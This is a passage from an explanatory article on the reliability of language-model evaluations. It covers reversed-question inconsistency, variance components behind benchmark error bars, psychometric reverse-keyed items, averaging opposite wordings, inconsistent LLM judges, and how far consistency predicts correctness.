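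Ambiguous reversals such as "Is it not probable that...?", which Hasan and colleagues tested, may therefore push some models towards "yes" and others away from it. The same prompt could then produce contradictions in opposite directions, so a tester who averaged the results across models would underestimate both.

A fixed preference for agreement doesn't explain the probability results either. When Imel and Qi took 2,304 requests from a simulated discussion, the probabilities Qwen gave to a claim and its opposite summed to 1.18 on average, which is consistent with such a preference. But after they added the official source text to the prompt, the average sum fell to 0.89, which is too low. A fixed preference for agreement would have kept it above 1.

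### Failing to follow the instruction

Some reversal failures may come from the difficulty of the reverse task rather than from faulty logic. Llama-3 did reasonably well when Ahn and Yin took its answer from the direct prompt, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they used only the reverse prompt. They attribute the drop to negation, but the reverse prompt also requires the model to list three or four options instead of one, and leaving one out makes the answer wrong.

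A direct question with several right answers would separate the two explanations. For the integer item, a tester could ask which of the five options satisfy 101 × n² ≤ 10,000. This question contains no negation, and the right answers are 7, 8 and 9. If Llama-3 also left out any of these, its trouble would be with lists.

*Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) considers the same problem in a method where models identify wrong options to eliminate. After testing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, the researchers suspected that the models themselves were limited, not just the rules for extracting answers. They suggest that models see mostly correct answers in training and get little practice at identifying incorrect ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training.

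Imel and Qi's software accepted only a single number between 0 and 1, so formatting problems can't explain the contradictions they found. Ignorance of the rule that the probabilities of two complementary claims sum to one can't fully explain them either. In one test, the prompt stated this rule. That made Gemma more consistent, but it made no difference to Llama when Llama had access to the record, and it increased Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when Qwen had no access.

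A model can also understand the reversed question and still report the wrong answer. Fluri and colleagues read GPT-3.5's worst responses to negated forecasting questions and found three kinds of mistake. Sometimes the model missed the "not" from the start, and sometimes it otherwise mistook the question for one about the opposite event. Other times it understood the question and reasoned correctly, but then gave the probability of the original event as its final answer. GPT-4 didn't show this problem on the same questions.

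Swapping two events without swapping "before" and "after" is a similar slip. But *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* also traces some contradictions about the order of events to models giving different dates for the same event. The reversal may not have caused those contradictions, and a tester would need to repeat the original question to find out.

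## What each kind does to a reliability figure

Psychologists have long used separate tests for steadiness over time, for wording and for a tendency to agree. They give people the same questionnaire twice (test-retest reliability) or give them two equivalent versions (parallel forms). They also include reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool" in a scale that measures worry, to catch people who agree with everything. Two guides for researchers, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), apply test-retest and parallel-forms reliability to language models. Reversed questions complete the match:

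| Test of people | Test of a model | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same questionnaire twice | Repeated runs of one prompt | Running this prompt again would give about the same score | Whether another wording would change the score |
| Parallel forms | Paraphrases | The score doesn't depend on the chosen wording | Whether the model leans towards one answer under every wording |
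| Reverse-keyed items | Reversed questions | The answers follow the content of the question, not a preference for "yes" or for high numbers | Whether the answers are right |

When people are retested, they remember their earlier answers, which can make them look more consistent than they are. Models avoid this problem because they start each new conversation afresh. But a company can update a model without telling its users, so a test repeated months later may be testing a different model.

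Reliability also limits validity, which is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. The correlation between a score and anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.64 can't correlate above 0.8 with the quality it stands for. Reliability sets no minimum for validity, so even a perfectly reliable score can measure the wrong thing.

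### The error bar on an average score

Benchmark results often come with a standard error, the typical distance between the reported average and the average that the tester wants to know. If a tester asks N items in V wordings, with R runs of each prompt, the square of the standard error is

Var(mean) = item/N + wording/V + item-by-wording/(NV) + run/(NVR)

Each numerator is a variance component. The item and run components are the same as in the earlier splits, but the variation between wordings now has two parts. The wording component measures how much a change of wording raises or lowers the score across all items. The item-by-wording component measures how much the change helps on some items and hurts on others. The formula assumes that the items and wordings are random samples of those the tester cares about.

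Suppose the components are 0.10 for items, 0.0009 for wordings, 0.03 for item-by-wording and 0.05 for runs. The wording component means that average scores under different wordings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, since √0.0009 = 0.03. With 1,000 items, the terms in millionths are:

| Wordings | Runs | Answers needed | Item | Wording | Item-by-wording | Run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
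| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 30 | 50 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 900 | 30 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 180 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 points |

Ten runs barely reduce the standard error, while five wordings nearly halve it with half as many answers. A tester could get most of that benefit with only 1,000 answers by dividing the 1,000 items among the five wordings, 200 to each, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. Adding items to a single wording helps much less, since even 10,000 items would leave an error of 3.0 points.

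The rate at which answers change between wordings is a poor guide to this error. In the example, single runs of two wordings would differ in correctness on about 16% of the items. Same-prompt disagreement accounts for 10 percentage points of that and the item-by-wording component for 6, but both mostly cancel out in an average over 1,000 items. The wording component adds only 0.2 points to the disagreement but accounts for 83% of the variance of the average score. The disagreement rate is therefore the more useful measure for someone who relies on single answers, while the wording component is more useful for comparing average scores.

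### Matching the error bar to the claim

The right standard error also depends on what the tester wants to claim. With one wording and one run, the same components give four different answers:

| Claim about the average score | Terms that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| On these questions, in this wording | Run | 0.7 points |
| On questions like these, in this wording | Item, item-by-wording, run | 1.3 points |
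| On these questions, however worded | Wording, item-by-wording, run | 3.1 points |
| On questions like these, however worded | All four | 3.3 points |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on questions like them (generalized accuracy). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the example, the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which is nearly twice the error for these particular questions in this wording and well under half the error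 for questions like these in any wording.

The distinction also affects rankings. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. They also split the variance into variance between questions and variance within them. Some models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results were more consistent on any one table problem than on any one argument, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to another than from one argument to another.

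*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls the variation between questions data noise and the variation between runs prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each model repeats its own answers on every run. With no prediction noise, an error bar calculated from reruns would be zero, and the second model would look better. But another random set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because a score of about 50 has a standard deviation of 5.

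Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the data noise cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other question by question. On HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, a difference between two models with about 50% accuracy must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if the tester treats their scores as unrelated. Pairing the scores lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

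The effect of a shared wording cancels in the same way only if it is equal for both models. *Brittlebench* found that paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by about five points but barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's.

Testers who measure prediction noise should compare the runs on each question, not the average scores of whole runs. If a model answers 100 questions by coin toss in each of five runs, a noise estimate based on the five average scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

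### Where the error comes from in practice

Error bars that ignore variation from the testing setup can be far too small. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also accounted for the choice of prompts and judges.

The safety test used AILuminate, a benchmark in which other models judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges over particular replies contributed another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently, which a tester who looked only at the average effect of wording would have missed.

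MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, can be scored without a judge. Differences between questions contributed about 80% of the variance, and differences in wording contributed 2.7%. The 2.7% is for an average over four wordings. With only one, the same components would give wording about 10%. Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran out of space before giving an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, so one faulty prompt can add more variance than all the acceptable ones together.

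These shares are very different from the 83% in the invented example, so a tester can't assume that adding wordings is always the best use of a budget. On MMLU, Messing found that it was better to add questions until they ran out and only then add wordings. Using the same budget to run each question three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. A small pilot test can show which source is largest before the tester runs the full test.

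As a benchmark grows, the setup terms account for a larger share of the uncertainty, because adding items shrinks all the other terms. Messing simulated this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. Intervals from one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all the judges and prompts 95% of the time. The actual rate was reasonably close to that with 100 comparisons, but only 78% with 2,000.

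Some leaderboards report only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### An error that averaging keeps

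The variance formula has no term for an error that is the same in every run and under every wording. Suppose a model's evidence supports a probability of t for a claim, but it reports t + b because it favours high numbers. More runs and more paraphrases bring the average closer to t + b, not to t. The mean squared error is

b² + variance

and only the variance shrinks. A narrow error bar around the wrong value is the result.

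Reversing the claim exposes the error. If the same preference applies, the model gives the opposite claim a probability of 1 − t + b. The two answers then sum to 1 + 2b, so the signed complement discrepancy δ is twice the bias. Reversal inconsistency can therefore persist even when repeats and paraphrases all agree.

Qwen3-0.6B is an extreme case, as it said "yes" to nearly everything in the tests by Hasan and colleagues. On plain questions whose right answer was "yes", two runs could have differed in correctness at most 0.6% of the time, so the model would have looked both accurate and reliable. Its accuracy was only 58% when the negated versions were included.

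The same problem has produced misleading reliability figures for models' "personalities". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and decision tasks designed for people. If a respondent's average answers to the forward and reverse-keyed items are F and R, on a scale with midpoint m, they estimate

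trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Across the five personality traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain this result.

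Psychologists often measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally count as good evidence of a stable trait. On balanced scales, the items were almost uncorrelated and alpha fell below zero, so the high values had reflected a preference for the same end of the scale across items.

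Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so that preference wasn't simply a tendency to agree. It wasn't trouble with negation either, because leaving out the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse answers by at most 0.08.

Reverse-keyed items have problems in human testing. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, point out that someone of average height can reasonably reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". The formula would count this as a bias towards disagreement. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to deal with response bias in people. Model testers have an advantage because many of the questions they ask have an exact opposite.

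### Averaging over opposite wordings

The psychologists' trait formula also gives a way to repair inconsistent probabilities. Imel and Qi average a model's answer for a claim, q₀, with the probability implied by its answer for the exact opposite, 1 − q₁:

r = (q₀ + 1 − q₁)/2

This is the trait estimate with a midpoint of 0.5. The repaired probability for the opposite claim is 1 − r, so the two probabilities always sum to one.

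The repair also reduces the average squared error. Let ℓ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and write u = q₀ and v = 1 − q₁, so that r is the average of u and v. Then

½[(u − ℓ)² + (v − ℓ)²] − (r − ℓ)² = (u − v)²/4 = δ²/4

because u − v = q₀ + q₁ − 1 = δ. The truth ℓ drops out, so the gain is the same whether the claim is true or false. For answers of 0.7 and 0.5, δ is 0.2 and r is 0.6. If the claim is true, the two original errors are 0.09 and 0.25, with an average of 0.17, while the repaired error is 0.16. The gain is 0.01, as the formula predicts.

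The guarantee applies only to the average of the two wordings. In this example the first answer had an error of 0.09, so anyone who used that wording would have done better without the repair. Averaging removes all of the bias only if the bias is equally strong for both wordings. If the model adds b₀ to one answer and b₁ to the other, r still contains an error of (b₀ − b₁)/2. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on shortening a personality questionnaire, calls the equivalent assumption about people improbable, partly because many reverse-keyed items contain a negation.

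The guarantee also doesn't cover a series of decisions in which each answer affects the next question. Imel and Qi tested this with groups of eight simulated people, whose probability estimates became part of one another's prompts for five rounds. Each prompt included an error-free record of the outcome. The table gives the average squared error after the last round.

| Model | Original claim | Opposite claim | Average of the two | After the repair |
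|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.116 |

The repair lowered the average error for all three models, but only Gemma's fell below its error with the better original wording. Telling the models that the two probabilities must sum to one lowered the average error further than the repair for Qwen (to 0.115) and Llama (to 0.142), but raised Gemma's to 0.290. The outcome therefore depends on the model, and six situations are too few to show which remedy is generally better.

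### Models that judge other models

When a tester uses one model to grade another's answers, the judge's inconsistency adds error to the other model's score. Judges can be very inconsistent even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent of the three judges reported, yet it gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations. Consistency also varies widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. For GPT-4o-mini, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports verdict flip rates from 0% on some questions to 46% on others. That study also compares two judging prompts, but only one asks the judge to think step by step, so any difference between their results can't be attributed to wording alone.

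Repeating the judgement and averaging the results reduces this noise, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this in essay marking. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of 12 judges reached a common standard of reliability with a single run, and the other three needed two. But each judge's scores were wrong in its own direction, and its severity hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

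A majority vote can make a bias worse. Suppose a judge compares two equally good replies and picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. Over nine runs in the same order, the majority will favour the first reply 90% of the time. The tester should swap the replies in half the runs and average the verdicts by reply rather than by position. Each reply then wins half the time on average, because going first helps both equally. Better paraphrases of the instructions wouldn't cancel the bias if the judge preferred the first reply under all of them.

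A constant bias does less harm if the tester only wants a ranking. A judge that takes five points off every essay still puts them in the right order, though it may fail some that should pass. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as optimism and clarity. Averaging the seven models' scores made the rankings reliable by a common standard for ten of the measures, but made the score levels reliable for only five.

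Averaging over judges and prompts can also bring verdicts closer to people's. On 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Messing found that a single judge giving scores from 1 to 5 agreed with the human vote 67.0% of the time, while an average over three judges and five prompts agreed 72.5%. Averaging also reduces how much developers can gain by chance from submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. With 27 versions, the expected gain was 56 rating points with one judge and one prompt, but 32 with the average.

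### Does consistency predict correctness?

An inconsistency guarantees some error. Rearranging the repair formula gives an average squared error of (r − ℓ)² + δ²/4 over a claim and its opposite, so the error is at least δ²/4. Disagreement between repeated answers also limits accuracy. If a question has one right answer and the model gives it with probability p, then 1 − D, the chance that two runs agree, is at least p². Accuracy on that question therefore can't exceed √(1 − D). For example, a model whose runs disagree 51% of the time on a question is right at most 70% of the time.

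Perfect consistency does not guarantee accuracy. A model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but its squared error is always 0.25. A model that gives a true claim 0.9 and its opposite 0.3 is inconsistent, since the two sum to 1.2, yet its average squared error is only 0.05. In Imel and Qi's feedback tests, the unrepaired Qwen and Llama did better than a constant 0.5, while Gemma did slightly worse even with the outcome in its prompt.

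In practice, consistent answers are more often right, because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) measured how well consistency separates right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. It compared repeating the question, paraphrasing it, and putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before it. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is more consistent than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

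| Question set | Repeats | Paraphrases | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

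Paraphrases were slightly less informative than plain repeats on all six sets, possibly because some changed the question's meaning. The signal was weakest on the two multiple-choice sets. With only a few options, wrong answers are more likely to match, and a model that prefers one position in the list will repeat the same wrong letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the options on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, and found that position preference explained a meaningful share of the agreement.

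Some errors recur so consistently that repeating the question won't reveal them. On GPQA, the same study found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for everyone who ran the test, although a minority of the questions appeared to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer in the answer key. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked trivia answers against three further runs. All three runs supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet's eight.

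Relying on agreement is most dangerous on hard questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found that AI agents were more often right on tasks where they took the same steps each time. But on the hardest tasks, defined as those on which the models averaged below 40%, the pattern reversed for three of the four models, and 52 of the 61 consistent results were wrong. That definition partly explains the high error rate, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because the inconsistent results came from the same tasks.

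*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which consistency-based detectors did worse than chance on errors that a model repeats. To estimate how many such errors a model makes, a tester needs a sample of questions with known answers.
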